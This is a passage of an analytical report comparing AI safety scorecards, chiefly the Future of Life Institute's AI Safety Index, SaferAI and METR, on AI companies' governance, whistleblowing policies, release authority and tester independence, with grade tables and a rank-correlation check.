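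Those rules prevent a company from buying a particular result, but a tester who hopes to be hired for the next model still has a reason not to raise problems with this one. The question on commercial dependency is therefore useful. Unlike a laboratory with twenty clients, one that gets most of its income from a single developer probably can't afford to lose that client.

Anthropic and Meta named outside testers in the survey but didn't answer the question about the testers' independence. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing. Question 17 defines an independent organisation as one without financial or governance ties, but Google DeepMind answered yes and then explained that it pays its testers. A yes therefore doesn't establish that a tester meets the Institute's definition.

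The grading sheet also covers whether testers can choose their methods, get enough access and publish what they find. The companies keep the most control over publication. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release results, and OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its system cards. METR published after such a review and reported that OpenAI's redactions had not changed its conclusions. Google DeepMind publishes its own summary of the testers' findings and has the final say over the wording. Anthropic lets testers publish after a company review, which may lead to redactions.

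The companies supply all of this information. The survey has no question for the testers about whether they felt free to criticise, and any who didn't would find it hard to say so in public.

### How independent is the Index?

The panel's seven reviewers give the grades, but the Future of Life Institute chooses the reviewers, companies, indicators and evidence. It also decided to make existential safety one of six equal domains, although it acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover the subject. Six of the nine companies received an F in that domain. A rater with other priorities could have left it out and published noticeably higher scores from the same reviewers.

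The Institute's main reply is that it separates gathering evidence from grading it. It says it applied the same search rules to every company and selected reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". The reviewers are volunteers, according to its two-page summary. But the Institute's description of the selection doesn't explain what would have counted as a conflict. Its biography of Trager notes that he regularly advises government and industry leaders. Whether this matters depends on which companies he advises, if any, and what he does for them.

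Several reviewers have taken strong public positions on the industry they grade. In comments published on the Index's web page, David Krueger of the University of Montreal calls companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, accuses them of planning to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

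Strong views are different from financial interests. Few people who know enough to grade these companies have no opinion of them, and a panel that excluded people with strong views might be easier for the companies to impress. The Institute accepts that panellists' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. If reviewers are strict with every company, all the scores fall and the ranking stays much the same. A preference that affects some companies more than others is a bigger danger, and views on regulation could easily have that effect.

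The Institute itself campaigns for AI regulation. In the press release for the December 2025 edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, complains that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants" and lobby against binding standards. In February 2026, the Institute launched Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules. Its home page lists the campaign and the Index together as recent projects.

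The grading scale for Information Sharing makes this preference explicit. It reserves an A for a company that "publicly and legislatively advocates for stronger safety and accountability standards". An F is for messaging that undermines safety regulation or misleads the public. There is a good case for including lobbying, since a company's efforts to weaken outside checks are evidence of its attitude toward oversight. But a company could also oppose a bill because it is badly drafted, and the scale gives reviewers no clear way to credit that.

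Two indicators in the same domain are harder to defend, because companies can gain credit from the Institute for cooperating with it and supporting its policy. One records whether a company completed the Institute's survey. The other records whether it endorsed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Institute organised that statement and, as Cumming's page shows, lists it among its projects.

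Answering a survey does make information public, which the domain is supposed to measure, but a company may benefit twice because its answers also serve as evidence elsewhere in the Index. Endorsing the statement is less closely related to information sharing, and unrelated to whether a safety committee can stop a release.

Neither indicator has a fixed weight. A reviewer who counted all ten indicators in the domain equally would give these two a fifth of the domain grade. Going from zero to 4.0 on both would then raise the domain score by 0.8 and the overall score by only 0.13, though that is more than six times the margin by which OpenAI missed a C+. Another reviewer could ignore both indicators, or treat the statement as the most important item in the domain.

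The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't find out which of these happened. Confidentiality lets a professor who might later want a company's cooperation or funding give it an F without its executives knowing who did so. But it also hides how far the reviewers disagreed, and whether one unusually harsh or generous grader decided a close result. The Institute could answer much of this criticism, with little risk to the reviewers, by publishing the range of grades in each domain without naming anyone.

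Z.ai's results suggest the two indicators have little effect on the grade. The company answered the survey, and Cumming reports that its chief executive signed the superintelligence statement. It still received a D for Information Sharing, the same as Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer the survey.

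## The Institute's governance grades from 2024 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024, and the July 2026 edition is the latest listed on its home page. Over the last three editions, the leading companies' grades for Governance and Accountability have moved closer together. Anthropic went from A- in summer 2025 to B- that winter and B in summer 2026. OpenAI went from C- to C+ to C, while Google DeepMind rose from D to C- and stayed there. On the Index's grade-point scale, the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind shrank from 2.7 points to 1.3.

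The table below adds the other companies. It includes Safety Frameworks grades because that is the domain in which reviewers consider most of the evidence on who can stop a release. The winter grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the summer grades from its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

| Company | Governance, winter 2025 | Governance, summer 2026 | Safety Frameworks, winter 2025 | Safety Frameworks, summer 2026 | Overall score, winter 2025 | Overall score, summer 2026 |
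|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B | C+ | B- | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C- | C+ | C | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | F | D- | D- | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D- | F | D- | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | D+ | D | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | Not rated | F | Not rated | 0.33 |

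Only Anthropic and Meta improved their governance grades between the two editions. Five companies' grades fell, three of them from D to F.

### Legal structures

Only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have a legal structure meant to let safety override profit. Both are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as returns. Each also has a separate body with power over the board.

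At Anthropic, that body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members have no financial stake in the company. The Trust can choose and remove a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority, which gives it power over the people who supervise the chief executive. Existing trustees choose new ones after consulting Anthropic, so management has little control over appointments. But a large enough majority of stockholders can change the arrangement. The required majority rises as the Trust gains power, according to the Future of Life Institute.

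OpenAI's equivalent is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which kept control when the company restructured in October 2025. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the whole business and can reverse management's decisions. The Foundation also received OpenAI equity worth about $130 billion, and it gets more if the company reaches a valuation milestone. It has promised to spend $25 billion on health and on technical work to make society more resilient to AI. A safety decision that lowers OpenAI's value could therefore leave the Foundation with less money for its projects, a conflict that Anthropic's trustees don't have.

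The other seven are ordinary for-profit companies. xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023 but gave up that status in May 2024 without announcing it, and was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later. A public purpose in a company's charter offers little protection if the owners can remove it without anyone noticing. SpaceX confirmed in February 2026 that it had acquired xAI.

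The Institute's description of Anthropic's structure has not changed since summer 2025, when the company had an A-. The grade's fall to B- and partial recovery to B must therefore come from the evidence on whistleblowing, or from reviewers judging the same facts differently.

### Whistleblowing policies on paper

The Future of Life Institute assessed the quality of whistleblowing policies by scoring each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helps people working on advanced AI who want to report risks, supported the assessment. Most of the items come from the ICC's guidelines, the European Union's whistleblowing directive and an international standard, and the Institute added some about AI. It gave a zero wherever it found no information.

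The Institute usually gathers the evidence and leaves the grading to reviewers, but it scored these policies itself before giving the reviewers the results.

| Part of the policy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who may use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
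| Quality checks on the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba and Mistral averaged 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero on everything.

The better policies describe how to make a report in much more detail than what happens afterwards. No company received credit for watching for retaliation in the year after an investigation, for measuring how well its system works, or for having an outsider certify the system. Meta's score of 2 for quality checks comes entirely from its staff training.

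The Institute writes in its summary that even the leaders score "at or near zero" on both investigations and quality checks, but its table supports this only for quality checks. On investigations, OpenAI received full marks for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Google scored well for having an independent person or department receive reports, and was the only company to receive any credit for letting staff appeal the outcome.

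Anthropic scored zero for response times, but California's SB 53 already requires developers to provide an anonymous channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. Anthropic employees covered by the law have a right to those updates even if the company's policy doesn't mention them, so the score reflects the policy's text more accurately than employees' legal protection.

OpenAI trails the other leading companies most clearly on provisions specific to AI. It scored 2 out of 10 for protecting staff who report that the company deceived outside evaluators, held back safety results or told regulators too little about a risk. Anthropic, Google and Meta all scored 10. These protections matter because outside testers depend heavily on what a developer tells them about its model, and an employee may be the only person able to correct a misleading account.

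A few of the marks are questionable. Anthropic scored zero on whether it has a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, yet the Institute notes in its evidence on safety frameworks that complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. Google scored 10 on all four AI safety items, but the table gives it 9 for the group. A 10 would raise its average to about 5.8 and put it ahead of Anthropic. The differences among the top three are too small to establish whose policy is best.

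Google's average is almost the same as Anthropic's, but its governance grade is C- and Anthropic's is B. This may be partly because Anthropic and OpenAI publish their policies, while Google DeepMind has no public policy and described its rules in the Institute's survey. Google also has an ordinary corporate structure and a longer record of disputes with staff. Reviewers evidently gave these other indicators a lot of weight.

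Meta makes its whistleblower policy available only to the people it covers, and is writing another procedure for reports about catastrophic risk. Those reports will go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The two officers also decide whether to release models, so an employee who thinks a release broke the rules would be reporting the decision to the people who made it.

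### How companies have treated their critics

A separate indicator covers companies' actual records, because a good policy is of little use if staff expect to lose their jobs for using it. The Institute considers it a sign of good practice if at least 70% of staff agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The evidence it gave reviewers contains no such survey from any of the nine companies, so reviewers had to rely mainly on disputes that became public.

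Meta drew the sharpest criticism. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote a critical memoir of her time there. Meta argued that she had broken a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company, and obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. The Future of Life Institute concluded that Meta's enforcement of the agreement undermines its otherwise reasonable policy scores. Meta also scored zero on whether it states that such agreements can't prevent staff from reporting safety concerns.

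The memoir case matters for safety, even though it isn't a report about a dangerous model, because Meta engineers deciding whether to speak up can see what happened to a former colleague who criticised the company. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would stop using non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, and the Institute found no publicly reported cases of retaliation there.

The evidence against OpenAI and Google is harder to interpret. OpenAI fired an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination, and the Institute's evidence does not establish that her objection led to the dismissal. An AI engineer claims that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google denies firing him for his opinions. A sales employee claimed that Google had retaliated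 against her for reporting a manager's behaviour, but a British employment tribunal dismissed her case.

Several of these disputes have nothing to do with AI safety, and Google DeepMind's record includes cases from Google's sales and cloud businesses. A company with a huge workforce will have more employment disputes than a small laboratory even if it treats people just as well. A clean record at a small company could mean that staff feel safe, that they have had nothing to report, or that they are too afraid to complain.

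### Who can stop a release

The five companies with published safety frameworks differ widely on who can stop a release. The table uses the framework versions reviewers had in June 2026.

| Company | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer approves, and the chief executive has the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate | Unclear whether the board or the Trust has a veto; both must approve in one special case | Outside review of compliance about once a year, and outside review of some risk reports |
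| OpenAI | Leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Outside audits of security controls |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | No body named | None described |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | The board oversees compliance but has no stated power over releases | None described |
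| xAI | Not stated | No body named | None described |

OpenAI has the clearest process for reversing a decision. Reviewers still object that leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, but the board committee receives information about these decisions and can intervene. If it doesn't, people outside the company may never find out, because the framework doesn't require OpenAI to tell an outside body when a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. The Institute recommends that OpenAI commit to notifying the authorities when this happens.

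Anthropic's arrangements look stronger on paper. After approving a risk report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must send their decision, the report and internal feedback on it to both the board and the Trust, so directors don't have to rely on management choosing to tell them about an objection. But the Future of Life Institute couldn't establish whether either body can veto the decision.

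Google DeepMind's framework names no body that could halt a release over executives' objections, and the Institute asked the company to appoint an executive risk officer and set up an independent audit. The criticism is partly about disclosure, since Google may well have such a body, but staff and regulators cannot hold an unnamed committee to its duties.

xAI could release a model despite a bad test result, because its framework allows that the model's expected benefits may outweigh the risks a particular benchmark reveals. The framework does not say who makes that judgement. Reviewers therefore considered its risk thresholds "effectively non-binding".

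### Why Anthropic's framework grade rose

Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B- in the same edition that criticised the company for retreating from its promise to pause development unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute attributes the view that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" to "reviewers" in its key findings, but to one reviewer in its more detailed findings. The average grade can rise even when one reviewer is severely critical.

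The rise may also have been tiny. A C+ covers domain scores from 2.3 up to 2.7, where a B- begins, so a change from 2.69 to 2.70 would have raised the grade. The change could have been much larger, but outsiders can't tell because the Institute doesn't publish scores for individual domains.

If reviewers did think better of the framework, its new provisions are the most likely reason. They judged it the most detailed of all, and credited it with outside reviews of compliance and of risk reports. The Institute describes the annual compliance review as a positive change from earlier commitments, but Anthropic's May 2025 policy already provided for one. The external review of risk reports is new. So is the special case in the table above, which requires both the board and the Trust to approve if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because competitors pose similar or greater risks. This adds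 a check on the kind of reasoning that reviewers disliked.

The grading scale makes such a rise easier. A grade of B requires defined thresholds and oversight with only minor gaps, while a C is for a framework that lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance. None of the grade descriptions covers whether a company has weakened an earlier promise, so a reviewer who follows the scale closely could give a higher grade to a fuller document that commits the company to less.

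Meta's result fits this explanation. Reviewers said Meta had also backtracked on pausing, but it published a longer framework in April 2026 and rose from D+ to C-. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, because it extended its framework to cover more risks and still fell from C+ to C. However, unlike Anthropic's and Meta's, its framework did not name the people who make the decision.

A second possibility is that Robert Trager, who joined the panel for this edition, raised the average. Suppose three other reviewers averaged 2.6 for Anthropic and he gave it a B:

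(3 × 2.6 + 3.0) ÷ 4 = 2.7

That would be enough for a B-. But OpenAI and xAI provide a rough test of whether the panel had become more generous, because neither had changed its framework since the winter edition. More generous grading should have tended to raise their grades, but OpenAI's stayed at C+ and xAI's fell from D+ to D. Trager could still have been more favourable to Anthropic in particular, or the existing reviewers could have changed how they weighted the indicators. Outsiders can't check either possibility without the individual grades. The Institute's written findings directly support only the explanation based on new provisions and greater detail.

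### Why Z.ai fell from D to F

The Institute found no public whistleblowing policy at Z.ai. It also found no reported retaliation and no leaks, and it reports no scandal that would explain the company's lower governance grade. Z.ai answered the Institute's survey but skipped the section on whistleblowing. China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, according to the Institute, so Z.ai has less legal reason to write a policy than its American competitors.

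Reviewers disagreed about how to grade a company on so little evidence. Some found "not much to evaluate" at Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of reported incidents. The Institute notes that a lack of incidents doesn't demonstrate robust accountability.

Even a sympathetic reviewer would have struggled to justify a D for Z.ai. If the reviewer weighted the four governance indicators equally and gave zero for the ordinary corporate structure, the missing public policy and the policy's quality, Z.ai would need an A on the remaining indicator, the company's record, to average 1.0 and earn a D. A B would bring the average to 0.75, which is a D-, and a C would bring it to 0.5, which is an F. The grading scale also reserves an F for companies whose governance is "absent or nominal". Z.ai's D in winter 2025 is therefore harder to explain than its F in summer 2026,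 unless the winter 2025 reviewers had better evidence or used very different weights.

Other companies' grades suggest that the panel became generally stricter about missing evidence. DeepSeek, which also had no policy and no reported incidents, fell from D to F in governance too. In Risk Assessment, all three Chinese companies dropped to F, Z.ai from D+ and the other two from D. Skipping part of the survey may have lowered Z.ai's grades, but it can't explain DeepSeek's drop, since DeepSeek didn't answer the survey at all.

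The new panel member is unlikely to have caused the fall alone. The Institute describes "some" reviewers taking one view of the missing evidence and "others" taking another, which suggests that at least four people graded the domain. If three of them had kept to an average of 1.0 and Trager had added a zero, Z.ai's score would have been:

(3 × 1.0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.75

That is still a D-. At least one other reviewer must also have graded below the winter panel's average. The Institute's findings fit best with several reviewers giving less credit for an empty record, although the Institute never says that they changed their approach.

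Alibaba Cloud's D- shows how much a written policy can affect a grade. In 2021, Alibaba dismissed an employee after she publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault and said the company had ignored her complaints. Reviewers held this against the company. But Alibaba has a code of ethics that lists where staff can report violations and forbids retaliation, and it finished above Z.ai, which had no such document and no known case of punishing a whistleblower.

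## Other published assessments of AI developers

METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI can do by itself, takes a simpler approach to safety frameworks than SaferAI or the Future of Life Institute. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine elements each framework contains but does not grade the frameworks.

METR is describing a kind of policy that it helped invent when it introduced the idea in 2023. Its first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies. The December 2025 version covers the same twelve companies that SaferAI scored. METR quotes passages from the frameworks so readers can compare the wording, and for some elements it adds the matching requirements in the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53.

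| Element | Frameworks that have it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
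| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Updating the policy | 12 | None |

Accountability, the element closest to independent oversight, is one of only three elements that METR found in every framework, but SaferAI's median governance score for the same companies is 20%.

### How twelve out of twelve can go with low marks

METR defines accountability as "intentions to implement both internal and external oversight mechanisms" that encourage a company to carry out its policy properly. A company can therefore qualify by stating its intentions. SaferAI gives a bare mention a score of 10% and marks down optional wording.

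METR also treats accountability as a single element, while SaferAI splits governance into many criteria and gives a zero for each one that a framework leaves out. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer with the powerless safety committee, adds a sentence to its framework saying that it intends to explore external audits. It now has an internal mechanism and an intention to arrange an external one, so METR could reasonably record accountability as present. SaferAI might give the committee 90%, as it did OpenAI's, and the sentence about audits 10%. With SaferAI's weights, Larkfield's governance score would be:

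(0.9 × 0.167 × 0.20) + (0.1 × 0.50 × 0.20) = 0.04

That is 4%, because Larkfield would get no points for a risk officer, internal audit, a board risk committee, whistleblowing or anything else in the dimension. Both results would be correct.

Frameworks that contain the same elements can receive different scores. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's frameworks both include METR's accountability element, but SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 12% for governance and Anthropic 49%. Six frameworks contain all nine of METR's elements (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft), and SaferAI's overall scores for them range from 18% to 34%.

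Stelling and colleagues write that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide, to assess whether its planned response is adequate, or to check afterwards whether it kept them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes a similar split between form and content outside governance. Many frameworks include the same activities, such as red teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities. But companies define their risk thresholds differently, test at different intervals and leave different safety margins between a test result and the threshold. They also promise different remedies. One framework may call for deleting a dangerous model's weights, while another calls only for pausing development.

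A table that records only whether a commitment exists can also fail to show when a company weakens it. METR lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having conditions for halting development. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's panel concluded that all four had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause unilaterally, and that some of the newer policies make action depend on what competitors do. A company could replace a firm promise to stop with a promise to stop unless a competitor carries on, and METR's table would still list it as having a condition for halting.

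METR's method is more useful when a framework lacks something entirely. Two readers might disagree about whether a clause deserves 25% or 50%, but they will seldom disagree about whether a framework contains any conditions for halting development. Four of the twelve contain none, a finding that doesn't depend on weights. Amazon and xAI, for instance, set conditions for halting a model's deployment but not its development.

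### An early proposal for grading frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a way to grade the content of frameworks. It appeared the month before SaferAI's first ratings. The rubric has seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make them more concrete, and each criterion is graded from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard").

They argue that companies should not "grade their own homework" and that governments should ultimately do the grading, with input from academics and civil society. Until then, they encourage anyone in those groups to use the rubric. Neither of the two main scorecards is based on it.

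The rubric's most interesting idea for oversight is in a footnote about combining grades. It suggests multiplying scores for three things: effectiveness (whether the framework would reduce the risk), adherence (whether the company would follow it) and assurance (whether outsiders could be confident of both). Independent oversight bears mainly on the last two. Multiplying punishes a single bad score much more than averaging does, as two invented frameworks show:

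| | Effectiveness | Adherence | Assurance | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good safeguards, almost no outside checks | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Middling throughout | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

The first framework scores slightly higher than the other when scores are averaged, but much lower when they are multiplied. SaferAI's weighted averages let a company with no auditor or board committee make up for this with high scores elsewhere, and multiplying would mostly prevent that. This seems right if outsiders rely on those checks to believe the rest of the document. It is too harsh if a company has good safeguards but has published little about who checks them.

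The suggested formula also puts a weight on each of the three scores, but the weights would not affect the ranking. Doubling the weight on assurance doubles every company's total, so the order stays the same. A rater who wanted assurance to count for more would have to square it or raise it to some other power.

### Scoring what companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on openness, using 100 indicators and one flagship model per company, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 4. The team came from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. Eight of the companies are also in the Institute's latest edition.

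Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that companies are especially closed about training data and environmental impact, which have little to do with who can stop a release. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the 2025 scores are hard to compare with the previous year's partly because standards became stricter, with several indicators now requiring disclosures to contain useful information.

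A high transparency score doesn't establish good oversight, because a company earns the same credit for disclosing a bad arrangement as a good one. If one of the 100 indicators covered release decisions, Larkfield could earn the point by announcing that its chief executive may ignore the safety committee. The disclosure would still be useful because staff, customers and regulators would know who had the final say on releases, which they can't learn from Google DeepMind's framework.

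Companies may supply much of the evidence themselves. According to Stanford CRFM, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer submitted reports on their own models, and the index team wrote the reports for Anthropic, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Midjourney. A company's staff know where its documents are and can publish something new to fill a gap, while outside researchers can only record what they find. Some of the difference between two companies' scores may therefore come from how much effort each put in. The Institute's survey raises the same problem, though different companies benefit. Anthropic, for example, answered the survey but did not submit its own transparency report.

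The index handled a possible conflict of interest more openly than SaferAI did in the case of G42. One of its researchers, Kevin Klyman, began a job at Google in October 2025, two months before publication. Wan and colleagues name him and state that the team had finalised all scores before he started, that he took no part afterwards, and that a colleague, Rishi Bommasani, independently reviewed his contributions. Readers may still wonder when he began talking to Google about the job.

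### Scoring companies' practices

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published an assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, the same four companies that lead the Institute's ranking. According to eWeek, the assessment found that the companies followed high-priority practices for general-purpose AI to varying degrees. It called for stronger documentation and controls in areas including risk assessment and the management of models after release.

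The recommendation about documentation is consistent with what SaferAI and the Institute found. But eWeek's summary gives no scores and doesn't mention boards, risk officers or audits, so it doesn't show whether Berkeley would rank the four companies' oversight differently.

*Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published in Tech Policy Press, describes earlier work on such standards by a team of Berkeley researchers, who developed practices and controls for identifying, analysing and reducing the risks of these systems. The team wanted governments to make such standards mandatory and give regulators enough authority and resources to enforce them. On that view, comparing voluntary practices is a step towards regulation but does not replace it.

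AI Lab Watch was a much smaller operation. Zach Stein-Perlman, who says he is worried that powerful AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe, collected public information on what companies were doing and scored it against actions they could take to improve safety. He covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek. The last full version of the scorecard, which he built from scratch to replace an older one, dates from 26 May 2025, according to his newsletter, *AI Lab Watch*.

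He grouped his criteria into categories and weighted both by how important he thought they were at the time. He set his standards with much more advanced models in mind. One category required companies to prepare to protect their model weights and code from the world's most capable hacking organisations by the time AI was greatly speeding up research. The Planning category covered whether a company had prepared for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety proves hard. A July 2025 copy of the scorecard (Stein-Perlman, 2025) appears to give Google DeepMind 26% for Planning, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1% and the other four companies 0%.

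Neither category covers who inside a company can check or stop a decision, but planning still matters to a safety committee. A committee that has ten days to decide how to respond to an unexpected test result is in a weaker position than one whose company settled its response a year earlier. When a plan already exists, the committee can object by asking management to follow it.

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked why the site then displayed so many numbers. Another, commenting on the post, called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. A reply in the discussion defended the numbers as much better than nothing and better than any substitute then available.

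It is fair to ask what the scores on any scorecard mean. SaferAI and the Institute at least publish their scales, although a score becomes less meaningful once a rater combines many marks into one total. A percentage based on one person's judgment of what matters most is harder to interpret, even when that person knows the subject well and links to the evidence. Stein-Perlman's evidence was probably more useful than his totals, as he said himself.

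The project was also fragile because it relied on one person. According to a notice on the site, Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining it as of September 2025 and might return to it or hand it over to someone else. The notice gives no reason. His scores therefore predate the frameworks that Anthropic and Meta published in 2026.

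## Why the scorecards rank the same companies differently

SaferAI scores Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Stelling and colleagues quote AI Lab Watch scores of 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta. The winter 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index also scored Google DeepMind well above Meta, at 2.08 to 1.10 on its grade-point scale. SaferAI's one-percentage-point gap is small enough to count as a tie, so the raters disagree mainly about how far apart the two companies are.

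SaferAI and the Index also rank the companies in a different order on governance. Of the five leading US developers, SaferAI ranks Google DeepMind last, while the Index ranks it third.

### Measuring the disagreement on governance

A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The table compares SaferAI's governance scores with the Future of Life Institute's grades for Governance and Accountability. It uses the winter 2025 grades because the summer 2026 grades reflect frameworks that SaferAI's paper does not cover.

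| Company | SaferAI governance score | Rank | Index governance grade | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 1 | B- | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35% | 2 | C+ | 2 |
| xAI | 16% | 3 | D | 4.5 |
| Meta | 15% | 4 | D | 4.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 5 | C- | 3 |

Another copy of SaferAI's paper lists Google DeepMind at 11%, but the company ranks last with either score. Meta and xAI have the same grade on the Index, so each gets a rank of 4.5, the average of fourth and fifth place.

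The average rank in both columns is 3. Subtracting 3 from every rank, multiplying each company's two results and adding up the products gives:

(-2 × -2) + (-1 × -1) + (0 × 1.5) + (1 × 1.5) + (2 × 0) = 6.5

The squares of the differences add up to 10 for SaferAI and 9.5 for the Index. The correlation is therefore:

6.5 ÷ √(10 × 9.5) = 0.67

Five companies are too few to support a general conclusion about the two scorecards, although their agreement here looks fairly good. Of the 120 possible orders of five companies, 16 would match the Index's grades at least as well as SaferAI's ranking does, so a random ranking would do at least as well about 13% of the time.

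Removing one company can also change the result a lot. The correlation rises to 0.95 without Google DeepMind and falls to 0.32 without Anthropic. Ranking by the Institute's unrounded scores, which break the tie by putting Meta slightly ahead of xAI (1.28 to 1.20), lowers the correlation to 0.60.

Only these five companies appear in both scorecards, so adding more companies can't fix this. The figure is best read as a description of this table, in which the raters agree about Anthropic and OpenAI and disagree sharply about Google DeepMind.

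### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have had a similar problem for years with ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of the best-known ESG raters on 924 companies that all six rated in 2014. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The average for governance was 0.30, lower than for environmental or social performance. A company in one rater's top tenth could be below average for another.

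Credit ratings, by contrast, correlate at 99%. Credit raters all estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and they work from financial reports whose standards have converged over a century. ESG raters have to decide what good performance means before they can measure it, and companies have much more freedom over what they report.

Berg and colleagues traced the disagreement to three sources:

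- **Scope:** the raters consider different things. One may count a company's lobbying while another leaves it out.
- **Measurement:** the raters consider the same thing but use different evidence for it. One may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.
- **Weight:** the raters differ on how much each thing should count.

To separate the three sources, they sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use or business ethics, and gave each company a score from each rater in every category that rater covered. They then worked out from each rater's published ratings how much each category counted. This gave all six ratings the same structure, so they could calculate how much each source contributed to the disagreement. Measurement accounted for 56%, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

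Differences in measurement accounted for so much of the disagreement that there is no easy fix. Raters could agree on common weights and still disagree almost as much. Berg and colleagues found the same result when they used a different set of categories, and again with data from 2017.

Part of the measurement problem was a "rater effect", also known as a halo effect, in which a company that scored well with a rater in one category tended to score well with that rater in the others. This explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and the category. The AI Safety Index could have the same effect, because one reviewer can grade a company in several domains. Anthropic had the best score in all six domains in winter 2025. That could be due to a halo effect, or Anthropic could have been better in every domain, and outsiders would need the individual reviewers'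 grades to find out. SaferAI's method gives some protection, since one researcher made the first pass on governance and another on the rest.

The same percentages may not apply to AI developers. Five companies are too few for the calculation, and the Institute doesn't publish grades for individual indicators. The three sources are still useful for sorting the disagreements one by one.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

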